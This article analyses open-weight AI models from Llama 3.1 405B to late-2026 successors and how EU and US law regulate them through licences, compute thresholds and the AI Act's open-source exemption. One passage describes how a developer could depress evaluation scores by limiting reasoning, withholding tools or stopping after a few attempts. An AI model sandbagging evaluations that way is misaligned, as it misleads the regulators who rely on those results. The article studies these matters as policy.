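# Very large open-weight AI models and their regulation: Llama 3.1 405B and its successors

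## Llama 3.1 405B and what it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, the public can download. Anyone with suitable computers can then run, study and change the model without asking its developer. On 23 July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. Meta believed it was the largest and most capable open-weight model at the time. Larger and stronger ones have followed, most of them from China, and lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have had to decide how to treat such models. This is difficult because AI rules tend to rely on the company that operates a model, and once the weights are public, there may be thousands of operators, many of whom nobody else knows about.

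### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Most of the computation is multiplying the input by very large tables of numbers called weights, or parameters. The program that does the multiplying is short and differs little from one model to another. Nearly all of a model's capability comes from the values of its weights, so anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model.

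Training sets those values, which start out random. The computer predicts the next token in a real text, compares its guess with the actual token, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper by Meta's Llama Team, reports that this stage used 15.6 trillion tokens of text, about half of it general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% multilingual text. Training used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Part of the model's legal treatment depends on that number of operations.

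This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text fluently but does not follow instructions. Meta then put the model through several rounds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good example answers, most of which earlier versions of the model had generated. In rejection sampling, the model produced several answers to a question and Meta kept only the best for further training. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of answers and shifted the weights towards the one that raters preferred. Post-training also taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and gave it most of its other safety behaviour.

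All of this is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. Anyone who has the weights can do more of it, for good purposes or bad. Meta also published the pre-trained version alongside the post-trained one, so a person who wants a model without refusal training can start from the pre-trained version instead of removing that training. A model's abilities can also improve after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Some of those techniques are open to outsiders who have the weights.

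### What Meta published, and on what terms

The release consisted of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all able to take in about 128,000 tokens at once. The largest came close to the best closed models of that summer, meaning models whose weights stay with their developer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 87.3%, against 89.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it trailed Claude by more, at 51.1% to 59.4%. The three were level on school mathematics problems. Meta called the model competitive with both rivals in its announcement, but the scores support the more careful wording in the technical paper, "close to matching the state-of-the-art".

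Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) gives several reasons for openness. Developers could adapt the model and run it anywhere without sharing data with Meta. They could also use the largest model to generate training data for smaller ones, or for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, added that open models would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few hands. He also openly stated a business motive, as the headline of Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing…* shows. Meta's apps run on phones whose rules Apple sets, and Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

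Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) lets users run, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free. Those who redistribute it must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release in July 2024 needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that passed 700 million users in 2026 would keep its rights.

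The licence includes an acceptable use policy that prohibits military uses, weapons development, malicious code, fraud and the operation of critical infrastructure, among many other things. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model.

*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that the previous licence prohibited developers from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The new licence allows this, provided that the name of any model they then distribute begins with "Llama". The distillation that Meta discussed would have breached the earlier terms.

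### Degrees of openness

Developers can give access to a model in several ways. With a hosted service, users send text to the developer's computers and get text back, while the weights stay on those computers. Some developers also offer hosted fine-tuning. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private variant on its own machines, and the customer uses that variant through the same service. The developer can still inspect the examples and monitor how people use the variant.

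A gated download gives users the file itself once they complete a form. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Meta (2024) requires visitors to share their contact details and accept the licence first. Meta's *Getting the models* describes the other route, in which the applicant fills in a form, accepts the licence and receives a download link by email. These forms do little to restrict access, because the licence lets every recipient pass copies on. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has republished Llama 3.1 in its own format with Meta's licence attached. Other developers put their weights on a public page with no form, which makes little difference to anyone determined to get the file.

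Full open source requires more than public weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

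Llama 3.1 405B does not meet this definition, partly because its licence excludes certain companies and uses. The Initiative had already objected to Meta's restrictions on use in July 2023, when it wrote that Llama 2 was not open source. Meta also disclosed too little about the training data. Its technical paper explains how it filtered and de-duplicated web pages and in what proportions it mixed subjects, so the European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose, was too harsh in finding nothing there about the data. But the paper does not identify the sources, and no outsider could rebuild the dataset from it. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term, although Meta's announcement uses "open source" throughout. EU law has its own test for whether such a licence counts as open source.

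A developer can also release a model under a permissive licence without disclosing its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it published its R1 model under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence. It also notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Allowing downloads is therefore a much bigger step than moving from a hosted service to hosted fine-tuning, which a company can reverse.

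### The controls that end on release

A developer that keeps a model's weights private has six main ways to control how people use it. Most of them work only because every request passes through the developer's computers.

| Control | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing users | The developer can check identities and refuse customers or whole countries | Ends; a form screens only those who download from the developer |
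| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and search them for abuse | Ends for every copy on other people's machines |
| Filtering | Separate programs can block dangerous requests and answers | Passes to whoever runs the copy |
| Banning | The developer can close an account | Ends, because running a copy needs no account |
| Patching | A correction reaches all users at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies go on working |
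| Withdrawing | The developer can switch the model off | Ends; the developer can only take down its own download page |

Suppose a fraud ring uses a model to write letters to pensioners that pose as letters from their bank. If the model is closed, the developer may notice the pattern, shut down the ring's accounts and train the model to refuse such requests. The ring can open new accounts or reword its requests, and may succeed for a while because these controls are imperfect. If the ring runs Llama 3.1 on a rented server, Meta will not see the letters. Even if Meta released a version the next day that refused to write them, the ring would have no reason to install it.

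The licence still applies after the weights are released, and the ring has breached it. To enforce it, however, Meta must learn of the breach, identify the people behind it and sue them in California, as the agreement specifies. The licence constrains a listed company that wants to stay on good terms with Meta, but it does little to deter someone who is already committing a crime.

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, through a host, a company that runs the model and sells access. Meta announced more than 25 partners for Llama 3.1, including Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. A host can choose, monitor, filter and ban its customers much as the developer of a closed model can. It can also run Llama Guard 3, a separate Meta model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Some of these controls therefore remain after release but are spread among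 many operators, and a person who runs a private copy can do without all of them. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers can no longer observe misuse or trace it to its source. Their admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own leading models.

A developer's precautions before release therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted service. Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, Meta could filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test it for misuse. After the release, Meta could not apply these measures to copies already in circulation.

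### Who can run a model of this size

Possessing the file is not enough. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer must hold all the weights in the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. At the usual precision of 16 bits each weight takes two bytes:

405 billion weights × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes (GB)

The standard AI server of 2024 had eight H100 chips with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all, so the model does not fit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta spread it over 16 chips in two such machines. The alternative is quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely. At one byte each, the weights need 405 GB, which leaves 235 GB for the working memory that each conversation uses.

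The true requirement is above 405 GB, because Meta applied the 8-bit format to most weights in the feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in the model, but left the attention layers and the first and last layers at 16 bits. According to Meta, the model still runs within a single server. A simpler version of the method did well on standard tests but occasionally produced garbled answers. Because the tests had missed this problem, Meta's engineers compared the quality scores of 100,000 responses at each precision. They found almost no difference once they had capped the scaling factors that caused the garbling.

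A server of this kind costs several hundred thousand dollars, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. In 2024 a university laboratory, a medium-sized firm, or a criminal group with money and a competent engineer could run the model, but the owner of an ordinary laptop could not. Meta's remark that developers can run Llama models "even locally on a laptop" fits the version with 8 billion parameters, which needs about 8 GB at one byte per parameter. In the same announcement, Meta acknowledged that the average developer would find the largest model challenging. Full fine-tuning is harder than running the model because the computer must hold several additional numbers for every weight during training. Other methods avoid most of this extra memory use by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

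Tse and colleagues conclude that, for the largest open-weight models, the danger of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This seems right for 2024, but it depends on the price of memory and the design of the models, both of which have since changed.

### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses every weight to produce every token. Meta chose this design because it made training more stable. Most large open-weight models since then use a mixture of experts, in which the model contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few. All the weights must still fit in memory, but the amount of computation depends on the much smaller number active for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. In August 2025 OpenAI,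 which had favored hosted services, released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The larger of the two has about 117 billion parameters. Two later models are larger than any of these, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion.

Meta meanwhile became more hesitant to release its models' weights. A year after Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be selective. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) connected this shift with the risks of "superintelligence". Meta's next family of models, Muse Spark, was closed at first. People could use version 1.1 only through Meta, which said it planned to release the weights of version 1.2.

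Meta kept to that plan and released the weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Its licence again has commercial limits. In 2024 Meta had published its best language model, but this time it held back its more advanced system, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

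The same release shows how much less hardware it now takes to run a very large model. Meta demonstrated the model on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At two bytes per weight, the model would need 1,632 GB, more than the two machines have together, so the demonstration must have used one byte per weight or less. The computers have to read all the active weights for each token, so memory speed limits how fast they can generate text. Each computer can read 1.2 terabytes a second from memory, and the 42 billion active weights take up 42 GB at one byte each, which allows at most about 28 tokens a second if the two machines work in turn. Llama 3.1 405B would fit on one of these computers at the same precision, but it could not exceed three tokens a second because all its weights are active.

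The lead among open-weight models changes hands every few months. In June 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 led with 51 on a combined index of tests, against 44 for the best models from DeepSeek and MiniMax (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). In early November, Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared the field on 3 December using a different index, built for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo was the leading American open-weight model with 323. The release of its weights two days earlier had ended Meta's claim to that position after less than seven weeks.

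Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked below the older Kimi K3 on Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro 29th and Kimi K3 22nd in the week to 22 November, only six points apart (1,482 and 1,488). The index of tests, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead, is the better guide for questions of regulation because Arena votes measure what people like rather than what a model can do.

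| Model | Weights public | Parameters (active per token) | Memory at one byte per weight | Servers of 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 405 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 671 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 744 GB | 2 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion) | 816 GB | 2 |
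| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 5 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 1,100 GB | 2 |

The strongest open-weight model is thus also the hardest of these to run. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence instead of a standard one, as Meta's did in 2024. The last column is based on 2024 servers. Newer AI chips hold two to three times as much memory as an H100, so a buyer in late 2026 would need fewer machines.

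## Training compute as the line between regulated and unregulated models

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a model's developer. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. Regulators use thresholds to pick out the few models that deserve close attention, and crossing one is not an offence. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold in EU law and below those that American lawmakers have chosen for models of its kind.

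### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators worry about what models can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A threshold based on training compute can be applied earlier, because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives further reasons. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects rich companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers early identification the main reason for the approach, but concedes that it works imperfectly. Early identification matters more for open-weight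 models than for closed ones, because an order to restrict a model achieves little once its weights are public.

The EU's AI Act requires a provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act's recitals assume that providers learn this early because training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. The Commission could therefore learn of a model months before anyone can download it, although the notice would contain little about risk at that stage.

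### Estimating a model's training compute

The standard estimate for a language model needs only two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B:

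6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta and Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, report the same figure. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations and everything after pre-training, so it slightly underestimates the compute for a model like Llama and may underestimate it more for newer models.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their actual speed and the length of the training run. Meta's 16,000 chips each performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 6.4 × 10^18 a second in total. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 69 days. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set out both methods. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both figures from every developer, since a large gap between them may indicate a false report.

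Such checks are useful because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Open-weight models are easier to check than closed ones because anyone can count the parameters in a published file, so only the number of tokens has to be taken on trust. Outsiders often have to infer a closed model's training compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

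### The thresholds in each law

The AI Act distinguishes two groups of models by training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this is about the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to a comparison of the drafts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Every large model in this field far exceeds both figures.

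The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. This classification brings further duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Status | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
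| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | None | Above |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Below |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Below |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26, including fine-tuning | Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Below |
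| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million in the bill of June 2025; later amendments moved towards California's revenue test | Below |

Llama 3.1 405B is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under European law, but the American laws do not cover it. Meta's revenue is far above SB 53's $500 million threshold, so the model falls outside that law only because of its training compute. To cross 10^26 operations with a model of this size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion.

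An analysis by the California Assembly shows that SB 1047 would also have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model. That is nearly as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so almost no one who adapts a published model would have reached the threshold.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of SB 53's obligations fall only on larger developers. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold for these developers from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold from the bill. A young company with little revenue can therefore publish the weights of a very large model and avoid most of the law, even though its model is as easy to download as Meta's.

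### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula must be the number of parameters active for each token, because the laws count operations and the idle parameters perform none. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, also has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

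DeepSeek's model was trained with a third of the compute set as the EU threshold, and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. Yet DeepSeek reported a score of 59.1% on GPQA, against Llama's 51.1%, and the two models were about level on MMLU. On this evidence, the EU threshold covers only the weaker of two models with similar ability.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model much closer to the line. It has 41 billion active parameters, and the company pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video:

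6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Inkling is above the threshold by about a tenth. If the company had stopped training at 40 trillion tokens, the same calculation would put the model just below the threshold. The last 5 trillion tokens seem very unlikely to have turned an ordinary model into one with systemic risk.

Two weeks later the company released a smaller model with 12 billion active parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that it performs about as well as Inkling. A model of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in pre-training only after about 139 trillion tokens, three times as many as Inkling needed, so the smaller model is almost certainly below the line.

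All these figures cover only pre-training, whereas the AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. The difference is small for DeepSeek-V3, whose later stages took less than 5% of the total chip time by DeepSeek's account, but it may be large for newer models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model, which has 17 billion active parameters, far surpasses the company's earlier ones. It attributes the improvement to more efficient pre-training and a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating these attempts takes a lot of compute, which 6 × N × D leaves out. Without figures for that run, an outsider cannot tell whether Inkling 2 Small exceeds the threshold.

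### Distillation and compute at run time

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose a company takes a published model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 5 billion tokens of worked solutions that a much stronger model wrote. The fine-tuning takes 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula, about one five-thousandth of the EU threshold. The improved model may solve problems that its original developer could not have taught it without a far larger training run. Most of the compute behind the new ability went into the stronger model, and that compute may not count toward the smaller model's total.

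Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to the finished model's parameters, with specific exceptions, and they offer rules for distillation and mixture-of-experts models. They also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that keep the counted compute under the threshold. A company that buys training data generated by another developer's model may not know how much compute was used to produce it.

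Compute also improves a model's answers after training. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 tends to do better when it can write more intermediate steps or make several attempts. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A user who has R1 make 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 20,000 tokens long, therefore uses about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in pre-training. If the user can reliably recognise a correct answer, for example by checking whether a program runs or crashes, the repeated attempts can solve problems the model usually gets wrong.

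*Beyond Training* (2026) observes that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in Executive Order 14110 counts the compute a model uses to answer requests. The developer of a closed model can limit how long it runs on a request, but users of an open-weight model set that limit themselves, so training compute is an even poorer guide to what they will later get out of it.

### How many models are above the EU threshold

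Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the total between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

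Whether this calls for a higher threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If regulators want to catch every model with a given level of ability, the threshold should fall over time, because better methods produce the same ability with less compute. If they want to study the most advanced models, it should rise, because the leading developers keep using more compute. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, review it twice a year, and concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because a regulator can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly.

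A threshold of 10^26 would free the open-weight models Llama 3.1 405B and Inkling from the presumption of systemic risk. Among the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain above it. Freeing Llama from the presumption would make sense, because it is far behind the best models of late 2026. But a threshold that rises with the compute used for the leading closed models would also miss open-weight models that reach the same abilities a little later with less compute, and nobody can withdraw those models once they are released.

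The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments, keeps the figure at 10^25.

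### Testing capability directly

Since compute is only a stand-in for capability, regulators could test capability itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety policies that define capability levels at which they must take stronger precautions. A capability threshold would treat Inkling and Inkling-Small alike if they perform alike. It would also cover a distilled model whose developer had used very little compute.

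The main objection is that tests need a trained model, and by then the developer has spent the money and may be days from publishing the weights. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A company that wants a low score can limit how long the model reasons, withhold useful tools or stop after a few attempts. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, which makes manipulation harder but does not produce results any earlier.

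*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international system that could halt dangerous training runs, rejects tests as the main trigger partly because they cannot cover every risk. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it applies at least as strongly to compute, which does not measure any particular risk. A better argument for compute is that it can be used first. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with other methods used for the final assessment.

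Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above a set threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

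*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using this power on ESM3, a protein-design model. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is a tenth of the EU threshold but would have exceeded the limit for biological models in Executive Order 14110. The same power could apply to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which would be misclassified on compute alone.

Designation can come too late for open-weight models, a weakness that matters little for closed ones. A developer that stays below the compute threshold has little reason to notify the Commission in advance, so officials may first hear of the model on the day its weights appear. If they designate it three months later, the developer takes on new duties, but the copies people downloaded in the meantime stay as they are.

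## The European Union's exemption for open-source models and where it ends

For developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, the EU's AI Act relaxes its rules on documentation and on appointing a local representative. This exemption ends when a model counts as posing systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B fails to qualify on two grounds, although Meta calls it open source.

### What providers owe and what the exemption lifts

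Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give that documentation to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to do so. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

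Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which of these duties providers are exempt from when they release a model as open source. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

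| Duty | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
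| EU representative for foreign providers, Article 54 | Lifted | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security, Article 55 | Does not apply | Applies |

The Act's recitals give two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and innovation, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the Commission keeps the copyright policy and the training summary mandatory for all developers. The copyright policy must include a way to detect and obey website owners' notices refusing data mining of their content. The extent of the mining right is still unsettled because a case on it is pending before the Court of Justice, as the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament.

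Whether a model is open does not show how dangerous it is, so the case for the exemption weakens as capability rises. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. A free licence makes that spread easier. The guidelines state only that such a licence is not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk. They add that a provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, since a model with good safeguards still carries risks that someone must keep assessing.

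### The licence test applied to Llama

In the Commission's view, a model qualifies for the exemption only if its free and open-source licence lets everyone obtain, use and modify it, and pass it on with or without changes. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and usable information about the model's abilities and limits, and must not charge for the model. Charging includes dual licences that are free for academics and paid for businesses, compulsory support contracts, and hosting the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. Optional paid services are allowed, so a company can give away the weights and sell access to the same model on its own servers.

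The terms of the Llama 3.1 licence fare as follows under this test.

| Llama 3.1 term | Commission's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may run, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free | The licence must grant all four rights | Passes, subject to the terms below |
| Meta's download pages ask for contact details | Identity checks are acceptable, but collecting personal data counts as charging unless it serves only security | Doubtful |
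| Redistributors must include the licence and display "Built with Llama" | A licence may require credit and comparable terms | Probably passes |
| Models that others improve with Llama, and then distribute, must have names that begin with "Llama" | Only limited conditions on distribution are acceptable | Doubtful |
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date need separate permission | Limits triggered by the number of users disqualify a licence | Fails |
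| The use policy prohibits military uses, weapons, malicious code, fraud, critical infrastructure and more | Safety restrictions must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory | Passes in part |

Llama 3.1's 700-million-user clause rules it out of the exemption, because the Commission lists user thresholds among its examples of disqualifying terms. This holds even though the clause affects only a handful of very large companies and Meta might grant them permission.

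The use policy is harder to judge. Any policy that restricts how a model is used fails the Open Source Initiative's definition, but the Commission accepts restrictions in fields where use would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on developing weapons or malicious code fits that description. A ban on all military uses seems disproportionate, because it would also stop a European defence ministry from using the model to translate supply manuals. If Meta removed the user threshold and narrowed the policy, Llama could plausibly pass the EU's test and still fail the Initiative's.

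DeepSeek-R1 avoids this problem because its MIT licence contains none of these limits. Muse Spark Open has commercial limits and probably does not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission also rejects licences that require separate commercial permission for particular uses.

According to one theory, Meta insisted on calling Llama "open source" because of the Act. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some obligations without adopting the Initiative's definition, so a company that used the label consistently might have hoped to persuade regulators that its models qualified. The exemption would have helped Meta with its smaller Llama models but not with the 405B. If Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, it used about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for systemic risk.

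The timing counts against the exemption as Meta's main motive for calling Llama open source. The dispute over whether Llama 2 was open source dates from July 2023, a year before the Act entered into force. The savings in paperwork are also small for a company of Meta's size. The exemption is still plausible as an additional motive. Since July 2025 the label has had no value under the Commission's reading, and Meta called Muse Spark Open "open-weight" when it announced the model.

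### Llama 3.1 405B under the Act

Llama 3.1 405B generates text and was trained with about 380 times the compute at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. Meta is its provider even when people download it from Hugging Face, because the Commission holds responsible the company that uploads a model, not the website that hosts it. A free release counts as placing the model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, as Meta's was.

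Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. That presumption disqualifies it from the open-source exemption, as its licence would have done anyway.

Meta could contest the presumption. The Act reserves the category for models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time the provider notifies the Commission. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models in July 2024 but is far behind them in late 2026, so Meta would have a good argument. However, the burden of proof would be on Meta, and the systemic-risk duties would continue until the Commission accepted the argument. Only those duties would then end. The licence would still fail the open-source test, so Meta would have to meet all the obligations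 in Article 53.

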